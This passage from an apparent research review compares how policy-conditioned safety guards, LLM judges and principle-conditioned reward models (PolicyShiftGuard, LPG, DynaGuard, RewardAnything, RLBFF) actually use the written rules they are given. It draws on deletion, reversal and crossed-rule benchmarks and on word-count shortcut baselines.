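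A model could also raise its Policy Shift Score without checking a policy's terms. For example, it could recognise that a picture involves drugs, notice that the drugs policy sounds strict, and block the picture. This is harder with the cultural policies, because the halal, Hindu and Japanese policies forbid different things and none is simply the strictest. The 7B guard gets 80.8% of the held-out cultural items right, compared with 45.5% for the model it started from, so it probably does use the terms of these policies.

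The 7B version of PolicyShiftGuard also does better on SafeEditBench, Piao and colleagues' test. Its score of 61.7 is still far from perfect, but it is 13 points above untrained Qwen, even though SafeEditBench's policies are long prose documents and PolicyShiftGuard was trained on short lists. This is the best evidence in either study that training on some image policies helps a model apply others.

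### Which parts of the training mattered

Randomising the order and identifiers of the policies raised the 7B model's average F1 after the first stage from 65.7 to 72.9, but lowered its Policy Shift Score on held-out policies from 67.2 to 57.5. Randomisation stops the model from using a policy's position or name as a shortcut, but doesn't force it to change its verdict when the policy's content changes.

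The second stage raised the score on held-out policies to 70.4, only about three points higher than ordinary SFT without randomisation had reached. Qwen started from zero, so most of the ability to handle held-out changes came from ordinary SFT on 16 varied policies. The second stage also lowered the 7B model's Policy Shift Score on trained policies from 83.1 to 73.8, and it raised the 3B model's average F1 by less than a point. Song and colleagues repeated the evaluations but not the training, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

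The second stage needed the pair loss. Without it, the 7B model's average F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9, and the 3B model's was 56.1 instead of 66.7. Both scores are lower than those after the first stage alone, so training on the matched pairs made the models worse when they learned from each prompt separately. This is surprising, because a model that ignores the policy can't do well on such pairs even with an ordinary loss.

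Song and colleagues infer that the benefit doesn't come from the extra data alone, but they don't establish why that data does harm without the pair loss. This may be because every second-stage example is borderline, whereas a third of the first-stage examples had the same verdict under any policy. Training on matched policies doesn't always require a special loss, since Feng and colleagues' guard for agent records learned from similar pairs without one.

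### Why the two studies disagree about reinforcement learning

Piao and colleagues conclude that RL helps a guard adapt to new policies, but Song and colleagues find that written reasoning and RL do worse than SFT on short answers. In their comparison, a 7B model that wrote out its reasoning and had RL as its last training stage averaged an F1 of 64.6, compared with 76.9 for PolicyShiftGuard. Both studies used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement, but the studies differed in their data, rewards and alternatives to RL.

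| | Piao and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT that RL competes with | one policy level, or QwenGuard's fixed categories | many policies, short answers, pair loss |
| What RL rewards | the correct verdict | the correct verdict and kind of risk, plus sound reasoning |
| Main evidence | unseen policy levels, other safety tests, general questions | F1 and changes of verdict on the same image |

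SFT may have done poorly in the first study because the policy never changed. The popular view that SFT memorises and RL generalises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on one written rule and tested them on another. In a navigation task, for example, the training prompts asked for compass directions and the test prompts asked for left or right turns. When the scenes were described in text, RL raised per-step accuracy under the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

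In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced this kind of failure and traced it to prompts that never varied. They trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When they renamed the commands in the prompt, a model trained with SFT never succeeded. When they kept the new prompt but accepted the old commands, it succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new names.

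They then used random words as commands in training and defined them in each prompt. Success with unfamiliar commands rose to 84–92%, compared with 55–76% for RL. SFT on L1 is an extreme case of training with an unvarying prompt, while PolicyShiftGuard's SFT used varied policies from the start.

The second study's result is weaker evidence about RL than it seems, because its RL model also wrote out its reasoning. After the first stage, before any RL, the 7B model that wrote reasoning already trailed the one that gave short answers by 8.9 points of average F1, out of an eventual gap of 12.3. RL then raised its score slightly, from 64.0 to 64.6. The RL model also never had the pair loss, since its reward scored each answer separately. Without the pair loss, short-answer training reached only 59.2, below the RL model's 64.6. The 3B models showed the same pattern, with 56.1 for short-answer training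 without the pair loss and 61.1 for RL. Song and colleagues' results therefore favour the pair loss over RL, but they don't show that SFT is better in general.

Reasoning may hurt accuracy by interfering with perception. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, asked models to name aircraft, flowers, cars and pets in photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 57.7% when it answered directly and 51.8% when it reasoned first. SFT on direct answers also beat SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model, and using RL to enforce longer reasoning lowered accuracy. However, reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy on pets by about ten points. The tasks involved no policies, so these results can explain mistakes about what an image shows but not mistakes about which rule applies.

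Reasoning does help untrained models adapt to policy changes. On PolicyShiftBench, it raised the average Policy Shift Score of the general-purpose Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6 to 29.8, though each verdict then took about 13 seconds instead of a tenth of a second. It also helped in Lin and colleagues' card game, where players combine four cards to make 24. When a new rule made face cards worth 12, more than any card in training, models trained by SFT on varied rules succeeded 9% of the time with direct answers and 90% with written reasoning. Reasoning is probably more useful when a rule requires calculation than when the difficulty is seeing a small logo or a number plate.

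*Jigsaw-R1* (2025), a study of visual jigsaw puzzles, found that RL generally transferred better than SFT, with or without written reasoning, so unvaried prompts and harmful reasoning don't explain every result in favour of RL. Neither group of guard researchers tried RL with short answers and a reward for answering correctly under both policies in a matched pair. That experiment would separate the effect of RL from the effects of reasoning and the pair loss.

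## Tests that delete, reverse or cross the rules

If someone deletes the only rule that a conversation breaks, a guard that reads its policy should change its verdict to "safe". Li and colleagues, who built a guard called the Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), first ran this test on three existing models. They also reordered the rules, which shouldn't change any verdict.

| Model | Changes to "safe" when the broken rule is deleted | Keeps its verdict when the order changes | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders |
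|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 79.6% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 82% | 89.1% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | – | 65.7% | 60.7% | 67.1% |

When Li and colleagues deleted only the rule that had been violated, DynaGuard-8B still reported a violation 64% of the time. When they deleted all the rules, it called nearly everything safe, and its F1 fell from 56.6% to below 6%. DynaGuard's answers therefore depended on having a policy, but often not on whether that policy contained the relevant rule.

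Li and colleagues conclude that training on policies eroded an ability that the general-purpose model still had. Their comparison doesn't establish this. DynaGuard-8B started from Qwen3-8B, which they didn't test, and not from Qwen3-4B. Also, a verdict can change to "safe" only if it was "unsafe" before, so each rate probably covers only the violations that the model caught. Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 26.9% with the full policy, so it caught few violations, and those may have been the ones most clearly linked to the rule. Still, 36% is a poor result for a guard meant to apply the rules it is given.

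Changing the order of the rules also had an effect, lowering DynaGuard-8B's accuracy by 7.4 points. GuardReasoner-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning, was the least consistent model, although its accuracy happened to rise. The large standard deviations of the consistency rates, which Li and colleagues cite as further evidence of arbitrary verdicts, add no information beyond the means. A yes-or-no measure with a mean of 0.796 always has a standard deviation of √(0.796 × 0.204), or 0.40, which is the figure they report for Qwen3-4B.

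### How LPG learned to name the broken rule

Li and colleagues built LPG's training data so that the same list of rules almost never appeared twice. They took about 40,000 examples, half from two datasets with written policies and half from ordinary safety datasets, and rewrote each category of harm as a one-sentence rule. They then gave each safety example a new list of between four and ten rules in random order. In 30% of cases, the list also included one or two rules from another dataset.

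The correct answer names the broken rule by its position, as in "unsafe, policy 3", which LPG can't memorise because the order keeps changing.

LPG also reasons before it answers, but it does so by passing its internal state forward through ten steps instead of writing words. Training pushes the first four steps to carry the user's intent and the other six to carry the relevant rules. LPG takes 0.6 to 0.9 seconds per case, compared with 7 to 10 seconds for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. Without the ten steps, its accuracy on DynaBench, the test of business rules, fell from 72.2% to 68.1%.

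To check whether LPG had avoided the earlier failures, Li and colleagues altered DynaBench. They shuffled the rules in half of the examples, and in 30% of the violations they deleted the broken rules and changed the correct answer to "safe". DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% on the original test to 59.5% on the altered one, while LPG's fell only from 73.9% to 72.2%. Part of LPG's advantage may come from labelling more examples "safe", which raises accuracy when violations become safe. On the original test, LPG had higher accuracy than DynaGuard-4B but a lower F1, which means that it detected fewer violations.

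### Citing a rule without applying it

Sadhu and colleagues then tested LPG itself. They gave it 200 cases, each with a list of five rules: one that the case broke and four unrelated ones. LPG flagged 182 of the cases. The table shows how many of those 182 verdicts became "safe" after various changes to the list.

| Change to the list | Verdicts that became "safe" | Share for a perfect guard |
|---|---|---|
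| Delete all the rules | 44.5% | 100% |
| Delete only the broken rule | 44.5% | 100% |
| Replace the broken rule with one that permits the case | 7.1% | 100% |
| Add more unrelated rules | 2.7% | 0% |

When the broken rule was in the list, LPG identified its position correctly 91–95% of the time. But replacing that rule with one that permitted the case changed only about 13 of the 182 verdicts.

The replacement rule, which permits the case, can be hard to tell from the original. In the earlier bank example, it uses the same words and numbers and only swaps the limits for retail and institutional accounts. A retail account with a balance of $2,500 is over the original limit of $1,000 but under the replacement limit of $5,000. LPG's verdicts therefore depended somewhat on whether the list had a rule on the right topic, and hardly at all on which limit the rule set for which account.

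LPG's training probably explains this. Every unsafe conversation in its safety data came with a list that included the violated rule. As Li and colleagues describe their data, no unsafe conversation reappeared with that rule missing or reversed and "safe" as the correct answer. A model could in principle learn the verdicts by judging the conversation alone, and use the list only to work out which rule number to write. It learns to find rules from the varied lists, but it isn't penalised for ignoring what the rules permit.

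*SingGuard* (2026) describes training data that would penalise this. Its developers edit the policy that applies to a piece of content, then relabel the content under the new policy. Some content changes from unsafe to safe, some changes from safe to unsafe, and some keeps its label. Llama Guard's training had already included changes from unsafe to safe, made by deleting rules.

### Rule blindness

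Sadhu and colleagues say a detector has rule blindness if its accuracy stays the same when someone deletes or replaces the governing rule. To look for rule blindness widely, they built a detector that needs little compute, called the Internal Compliance Score. It uses a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text.

1. Run the model on ten compliant and ten violating texts, and record the activations at the last token of each.
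2. Average each group, subtract the violating average from the compliant one, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *d*.
3. For a new text with activations *a*, compute the score *a*·*d*. A higher score means that the text looks more compliant.

The test used OmniCompliance, a collection of rules and cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, such as data protection, health privacy and finance. The score's mean AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule, 0.955 with no rule, 0.955 with a rule from a different area, and 0.563 with the rule but no case. AUROC did not fall significantly in any of the 20 areas when the rule was missing, and four larger models gave nearly the same result.

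The detector's small loss when the rules are deleted is weak evidence that it can't use rules, because a detector can score well on OmniCompliance without them. A simple model that counts words and never sees the rule has an AUROC of 0.931 on the same cases. If the answer can be predicted from the case alone, a detector that understood every rule would also lose little when the rules were deleted. The detector's score also depends on whether the text ends with the case or the rule. Its AUROC fell to 0.668 when the rule came after the case.

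*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), an independent study, found a similar weakness without using written policies. It trained activation-based detectors on harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request about the same topic. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. At the thresholds set in training, the detectors caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. They had learned to recognise risky topics, which is useful for ranking cases but not for deciding which ones a rule allows.

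### Crossing two rules with two cases

Sadhu and colleagues built the crossed benchmark that the bank example comes from to rule out both shortcuts, judging by the case alone and judging by the rule's wording alone. It has 200 templates in eight areas of regulation. Each template combines two rules with two cases to make four rule-case pairs, for a total of 800. Both cases contain the same number, which lies between the rule's two limits, and differ only in the category that decides which limit applies. A program works out the correct verdict by comparing the number with that limit, so no person or language model has to judge it.

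Each rule and each case appears once labelled "violation" and once labelled "compliant". A word-count model therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.500, whether it is given the rule, the case or both. A manual check of 45 templates found four with small grammar or capitalisation errors and none with a design flaw.

| Detector | AUROC | All four cells right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
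| Internal Compliance Score, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best detector trained on the crossed cases themselves | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| LPG | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answering at once | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Most of these scores are below the 6.25% expected from random guessing. As in the refund example, a detector whose answers depend only on the case never gets all four right.

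Sadhu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard with the guards' own fixed lists of harms and without the rule, so those results can't show whether a guard reads the rule it is given. LPG is the only guard in the table that received the rule. The audit did not include DynaGuard, AdaGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard, so we don't know whether guards of this kind would pass. The claim that policy-conditioned guards are rule-blind therefore rests mainly on one model with four billion weights.

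The last two rows are more informative because they compare a model with itself. Llama-3.1-8B never got all four cells right when it had to answer with a single token, and usually did when it could reason step by step. But the reasoning test used only 40 of the 200 templates, with one prompt and one run. The 74.4% is 29 out of 39, so one template seems to have dropped out, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 85%. Reasoning also gave the model far more computation. The result shows that a fairly small model can solve the task, but not that it has to reason in words to do so.

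Other evidence also suggests that reasoning helps. In Li and colleagues' deletion test, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's rate of correct changes from 64% to 82%. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort on SafePyramid, using a measure that gives some credit for nearly complete answers. The extra effort made little difference on independent rules, but added 5.5 points on rules with exceptions and conditions and 14.5 points on invented frameworks.

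All the crossed rules depend on numeric limits that vary by category. To apply one, a model has to identify the category, find its limit and compare two numbers. A guard could fail at this and still correctly apply a rule against offering discounts. For example, DynaGuard's error rates were far higher on items that required counting than on those involving unfamiliar industries.

A small test with other kinds of rules gave better results for a fast classifier. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) built the classifier from a model with two billion weights. It answers in about 58 milliseconds, without written reasoning, and makes two separate choices, one between "compliant" and "violation" and one between "safe" and "unsafe". They edited rules about recipients, publication, storage region, retention periods and security authorisation without changing the classifier.

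On 30 cases where the edit changed the correct answer, the first output was right under both versions of the rule 21 times. It made no mistakes on 30 control cases, where the answer should have stayed the same. The second output got all 30 changed cases right but only 24 of the controls. Its six errors all involved retention periods, where it kept labelling a lawful period of 14 days unsafe. The samples are small, and the edited rules belong to areas that the classifier had trained on. But the results are evidence against the idea that a detector must reason in words to follow an edited rule, and they are consistent with the suspicion that numeric limits are especially hard.

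### Benchmarks that a word count can pass

The audit also affects how to read results from other benchmarks. Sadhu and colleagues tested seven of them with a word-count model that gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere in the data. They gave the model both the rule and the case on OmniCompliance, only the rule on SafePyramid, and only the case on the other five.

| Benchmark | AUROC of word counts |
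|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 |
| SafePyramid (rule text only) | above 0.90 |
| OmniCompliance (rule and case) | 0.896 |
| CompliBench | 0.879 |
| FlexBench | 0.802 |
| IFEval | 0.574 |

Sadhu and colleagues blame the way people build such benchmarks. When somebody decides that a case will be a violation and then writes text to match, the decision leaves traces in the vocabulary. Labels from human experts don't remove these traces. AIReg-Bench has such labels, but the style of its documents is still enough to predict most of the answers. IFEval is different because a program checks each answer after a model has written it.

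The word-count model's DynaBench figure comes from training on part of the test set and predicting the rest. When the model learned from DynaBench's separate training set, its F1 on the test was 0.51 to 0.61, below the 0.66 it would get by flagging everything. So violations and compliant conversations do use different words in the test, but a word counter can't learn that difference from the training data. DynaGuard's F1 of 73.1% therefore can't come from memorising the vocabulary of its training examples.

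A language model might still recognise violations from the conversation alone, since it has learned much more about wrongdoing than a word counter has. LPG apparently can. Its AUROC on DynaBench was 0.913 with no policy, 0.681 with the correct policy and 0.687 with an unrelated one. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the policy pushed part of the conversation out of LPG's 1,024-token input, so the two lower figures may be poor evidence of how it normally performs. But the first figure shows that a guard can rank these conversations well without any policy. This is compatible with the very low F1 that Li and colleagues measured for other models without a policy, because a model can label every conversation "safe" and still give violations a slightly higher violation score than the rest.

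High accuracy on DynaBench alone is therefore poor evidence that a model reads the rules. This weakens the case for AdaGuard as well as DynaGuard, because AdaGuard's 76.8% on DynaBench was the main sign that it could apply rules from another collection. DynaGuard's 78.2% on IFEval is harder to explain by a shortcut, since word counts do little better than chance there. However, the two studies used answers from different models. For image guards, the Policy Shift Score avoids this problem because a model that judges only the picture scores zero.

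SafePyramid has the opposite weakness. The text of a rule often helps predict whether a conversation breaks it, while the conversation alone doesn't. This may be because the benchmark includes many distractor rules, which are on topic but never broken, and their wording may differ from that of the other rules. On pairs with identical rule text and opposite answers, predictions based on word counts score exactly 0.5, which is chance. This shortcut can only raise scores, so it doesn't explain GPT-5.5's poor results on the invented frameworks.

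### Larger models and easier cases

The follow-up *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models of up to 70 billion weights on about 3,900 OmniCompliance cases per model. The researchers changed the rule in three ways: deleting it, replacing it with a rule from another area, or negating its obligations by turning "must" into "must not". The table shows how often the verdict changed.

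| Model | Rule deleted | Rule replaced | Rule negated | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 51.1% |

About half of the cases are violations. If nothing counts as a violation without a relevant rule, a model that followed the rules perfectly would change its verdict in about half of the cases after a deletion or replacement. The models tested changed far fewer verdicts, and the 70B model was no more sensitive than the smaller ones.

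But the setup made it hard for the models to use the rule. The prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, which sometimes removed the part that mattered. The models also had to answer in one word, as Llama-3.1-8B did when it failed the crossed benchmark. Llama Guard 3 received the rule this time, as a custom category, but it answered "compliant" in 98.5% of cases, which looks more like a failure to handle the format than evidence about how well it reads rules.

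Deleting the rule is also a weak test when the case gives away the answer, so Sadhu and colleagues looked separately at cases where deletion had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, and replacing the rule changed 73–78% of the verdicts in them. They take this to mean that models follow the rule when the verdict depends on it.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The test used only cases where removing the rule had changed the verdict, and a rule from an unrelated area gives the model no more relevant information than no rule at all, so a high rate of change was likely. Given each model's mix of verdicts on these cases, 67–72% would be expected to change even if the verdicts before and after the swap were unrelated, and only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded its expected rate. Negating the rule, which keeps the topic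 but reverses the obligation, changed only 33–52% of verdicts.

Asking the five models to quote the relevant clause before giving a verdict didn't significantly improve any of them either. Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.8 points on the cases where Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts had never changed. As with LPG, identifying the right text and applying it seem to be separate skills.

How often a model changes its verdict depends heavily on the type of case, so the low rates on OmniCompliance are partly due to that dataset. On ContractNLI, where the model has to decide whether a contract supports or contradicts a statement, Llama-3.3-70B changed 31.8% of its verdicts when the researchers altered the statement. Its accuracy with the original statements was 78.6%.

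These results don't cover the strongest current models. The first audit tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on an earlier set of 208 pairs that kept the case fixed and changed only the rule. The three models scored between 23% and 59%, compared with 86.5% for the local Llama-3.1-8B judge. The rule's tone alone predicts the answer in that set, so Sadhu and colleagues don't treat the low scores as evidence that the larger models are more rule-blind. They report no results for these models on the crossed benchmark.

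### Reversed, relaxed and renumbered criteria

Studies of language models that grade other models' answers have found the same problem. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 1,000 conversations about health, each with an answer and a criterion for grading it. A language model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, leaving the conversation and answer unchanged. The judge's verdict should have reversed every time, but it reversed for only 16.8% of the pairs of criteria with Gemma as the judge and 32.2% with Llama. Some of the rewritten criteria may not have been true opposites, since the researchers checked them only informally, but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

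Judges can also be sensitive to surface features of a rubric. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of the levels in scoring rubrics but kept each level's description. The researchers converted the new scores back to the original scale and compared them with the judges' earlier scores. The two sets differed more than when the judges graded the same answers twice with an unchanged rubric. The judges had apparently relied partly on what a high number usually means.

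The clearest evidence that models don't completely ignore the written rules comes from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which replaced strict safety policies with lenient ones. This changed 32–71% of verdicts, and at least 99% of those changes were in the right direction, from "unsafe" to "safe". Moving the exceptions elsewhere in the policy changed another 6–9% of verdicts, even though the policy's meaning stayed the same.

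These results can be reconciled with the failures because a judge can tell a lenient policy from a strict one by its general tone and become more permissive throughout, without working out how each rule applies to the case. The judge can't use tone to distinguish two bank rules that differ only in which account has the higher limit.

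## Reward models that take principles as input

A reward model scores or ranks another model's answers, and developers use the scores to train that model with reinforcement learning. If a reward model misreads a written criterion, as many of the judges above did, every model trained on its scores can learn the error.

Most reward models learn a single idea of a good answer. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns a score *r* for each answer so that, under the standard Bradley–Terry formula,

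*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

The formula does not include the reason behind a choice. Suppose 65% of annotators choose a detailed answer over a brief one. The best-fitting score gap is ln(65/35), or about 0.62, and the model favours the detailed answer for every user. A company that wants brief replies from its customer service bot has to collect new comparisons and train again. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note that annotators often agree on only about 65% of such choices, which they attribute to missing information about who is asking and why.

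A reward model that takes a written principle *P* as input gives an answer *y* to a prompt *x* the score *r*(*P*, *x*, *y*). In theory, a company can then edit *P* instead of retraining the reward model.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues considered reward models that take a task description in ordinary language as input. They suggested that surprising inputs might become rare if training covered the space of descriptions densely. The regression experiments by Goddard and colleagues suggest a limit to this hope, since models trained on many tasks from a narrow range succeeded only within that range.

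SALMON (2023) was the first large attempt to build such a model, which its developers called an "instructable" reward model. They released a chatbot trained with it, but not the reward model or its training data. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that the SALMON team also didn't systematically test whether the reward model could adapt to new principles. Their project, *RewardAnything*, was meant to fill that gap.

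### How RewardAnything learned to rank answers

Yu and colleagues compiled 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. One favours answers with a clear flow of information, and another gentle teasing about the user's question. They trained RewardAnything on 150 of the principles and kept the other 50 for a benchmark, RABench. The test principles are new, but they come from the same collection and five categories as the training principles.

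The researchers produced the correct rankings in four steps.

1. Ten language models answered each prompt, all with an instruction to follow the principle.
2. Four language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the principle, and ranked the answers.
3. An algorithm searched the four rankings for the longest chain of answers in which enough judges, for example three of the four, supported each step.
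4. For the benchmark only, two people checked each ranking, and the researchers kept the rankings that both accepted.

The algorithm in the third step puts any answers left out of the chain at the end of the ranking. Suppose four judges rank answers A, B, C and D, and disagree only about the order of B and C. The algorithm can choose the chain A, B, D and then add C, which puts C below D even though all four judges thought C was better. Human checkers could catch such errors in the benchmark, RABench, which contains 1,002 rankings (equivalent to 31,806 pairs of answers), but nobody checked the roughly 4,000 training rankings. The two checkers agreed 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

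RewardAnything started from Qwen3-8B and learned by RL. It reads the principle, the prompt and all the answers together, writes out its reasoning, and then gives scores and a ranking. For each input, training sampled 20 such evaluations and rewarded each one:

reward = 0.15 × format + 0.85 × accuracy

The accuracy part penalises mistakes in proportion to their size. If the correct scores for three answers are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two is penalised more than swapping the last two. It also rewards scores that are close to the correct ones or have a similar spread, and rankings that match the correct ranking overall and at the top.

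### Scores on the held-out principles

The table gives the share of pairs that each version put in the right order on RABench, where guessing gives about 50%.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3% |
| Principles removed from training and use | 67.4% |
| Trained on pairs instead of whole lists | 73.2% |
| SFT instead of RL | 62.3% |
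| Accuracy reward for exact matches only | 78.2% |
| No format reward | 78.5% |
| No written reasoning during use | 73.9% |

The version without principles is the most useful comparison here, because it can learn only a general preference for some answers over others. It scores 17.4 points above chance, and the principles add another 14.5. So RewardAnything does use the text, but a model can achieve more than half of its gain over chance without it. This is probably because all ten models were trying to follow the same principle, and a stronger model is likely to both follow it more closely and write a better answer in general.

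RewardAnything's improvement over Qwen3-8B may be smaller than it looks. Yu and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total. Without ties, accuracy should equal (1 + τ)/2, and it does for the three conventional reward models in their comparison. RewardAnything's τ of 0.653 implies 82.6%, close to its reported accuracy, but Qwen3-8B's τ of 0.530 implies 76.5%, and its reported accuracy is 71.3%. Perhaps some of Qwen's outputs were unusable, and the researchers counted them as errors in accuracy but left them out of τ. If so, training improved the rankings by about six percentage points, and the rest of the gain came from producing valid output.

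Yu and colleagues take the low SFT score as a sign that SFT memorises while RL generalises. However, the training data contained rankings without written reasoning, so the SFT version probably learned to answer without reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowers RewardAnything's score by eight points, so its absence would explain only part of the SFT version's low score.

The same four judges labelled the training data and RABench, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model predicts their preferences. GPT-4.1, one of the four, has the highest score at 82.5%.

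### Two principles that reverse a ranking

Each answer in RABench was written for one principle, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would rank the same answers differently under another principle. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset that tests this. In one example, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and which of two answers is better depends on which of two criteria is applied.

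| Criterion | Answer about nutrition and history | Answer about economics |
|---|---|---|
| Uses verified nutritional and historical facts | preferred | rejected |
| Considers the economic impact on the food industry | rejected | preferred |

As in the refund example, a model can't be right both times if it ignores the criterion or only adds a separate score for it. The criterion has to change which qualities of an answer the model rewards.

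GPT-4 Turbo generated the dataset, which has 10,167 such pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. The two sets share no prompts. Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B Mistral reward model on the training pairs and on ordinary preference data. They compared it with other models on their own test and on Preference Bench, an earlier benchmark that supplies a criterion with each pair of answers.

| Model | Reversal test, no criterion | Reversal test, with criterion | Preference Bench, no criterion | Preference Bench, with criterion |
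|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 50.3% | 79.9% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Mistral reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 51.1% | 98.5% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 85.4% | 86.0% |

Prometheus-2 does just as well on Preference Bench without the criterion, so a 95% score on that benchmark is not evidence that it uses criteria. On the reversal test, its accuracy drops to 79.9%.

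A weakness of the reversal test is that its criteria often name a topic, so a model can, for example, choose the answer about economics because it shares words with the criterion about economics. Pitis and colleagues accepted easy judgments to get labels that people would agree with. But fine-tuning also raised the model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on another research group's dataset, where the context is a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a chatbot).

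Pitis and colleagues also tried an inverted criterion, telling the models that they were looking for bad examples and that poor answers should get higher ratings. A model that followed this would reverse its usual choices. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, the fine-tuned model agreed with the preferred answers 77.2% of the time without a criterion. With the inverted criterion, agreement fell only to 51.8%, while a full reversal would have given 22.8%. On Preference Bench, it fell from 91.3% to 29.3%, and a full reversal would have given 8.7%. Prometheus-2 still chose the better answer 71.1% of the time on Preference Bench.

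Training on thousands of reversals between reasonable criteria carried over only partly to a criterion that rewards bad answers. This is what one would expect if the models combine the written criterion with a general preference for good answers and can't fully switch that preference off. The models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

A judge that fails to reverse its verdict may be misreading the answers rather than ignoring the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom changed its verdict when the criterion was reversed. In another test, the researchers kept the criterion and replaced an answer designed to satisfy it with one designed to violate it. The verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, so this judge was apparently poor at reading answers as well as criteria.

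Other recent work reverses preferences that the model infers from examples. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a reward model to infer what users want from up to 16 earlier choices. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as it received more of these choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a way to test reversals by switching which answer won in the earlier choices, then keeping only the cases where the dataset's rules guarantee that every user consistent with the new choices would prefer the other answer. Neither method shows whether a model can follow a written principle, but checking that the preferred answer really reverses would improve tests with written principles too, because a criterion rewritten to mean the opposite doesn't always do so.

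### A benchmark that can be passed without the principles

*RLBFF*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia (2025), provides the clearest evidence that a general preference can look like principle-following. They used a language model to extract principles from people's written comments on answers, along with whether each answer met them. They kept only principles on which different annotators' comments agreed, which left 1,414 distinct principles, over half of them single words such as "clarity". They then trained a 70B model to predict "yes" or "no" for whether an answer satisfies a principle, and used the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" as the reward.

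To test it, they built PrincipleBench, which has 487 pairs of answers. In each pair, three annotators agreed that one answer satisfied a principle and the other didn't. The new model scored 91.6%. A conventional reward model, trained on similar data but given no principle, scored 89.5%, a difference of about ten pairs.

The conventional model does so well because the benchmark covers only things people nearly always want: clarity, accuracy, relevance, no repetition, the right language, essential information and completeness. An answer that clearly fails on one of these is usually worse overall. The benchmark's principles aren't very new either, since clarity, accuracy and relevance are also the most common words in the training principles.

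RewardAnything's score of only 73.5% on PrincipleBench doesn't show that it follows principles badly, because it is a much smaller model and had to choose correctly with the answers in both orders, whereas the other two models score each answer separately. Its accuracy depends a lot on the order. On JudgeBench, another test of reward models, it was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

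Training on varied principles seems to help a little, even when the model is given the same principle for every question. Wang and colleagues' model scored 81.9% on RM-Bench when given only the principle "accuracy of information", compared with 79.9% for a version trained on the single principle of helpfulness. The two scored about the same on JudgeBench. When the researchers chose a suitable principle for each category of question, the first model's scores rose to 83.6% on RM-Bench and from 70.9% to 76.3% on JudgeBench. The text of the principle therefore affects the model's verdicts, but much less than in the reversal test, where every answer depends on it.

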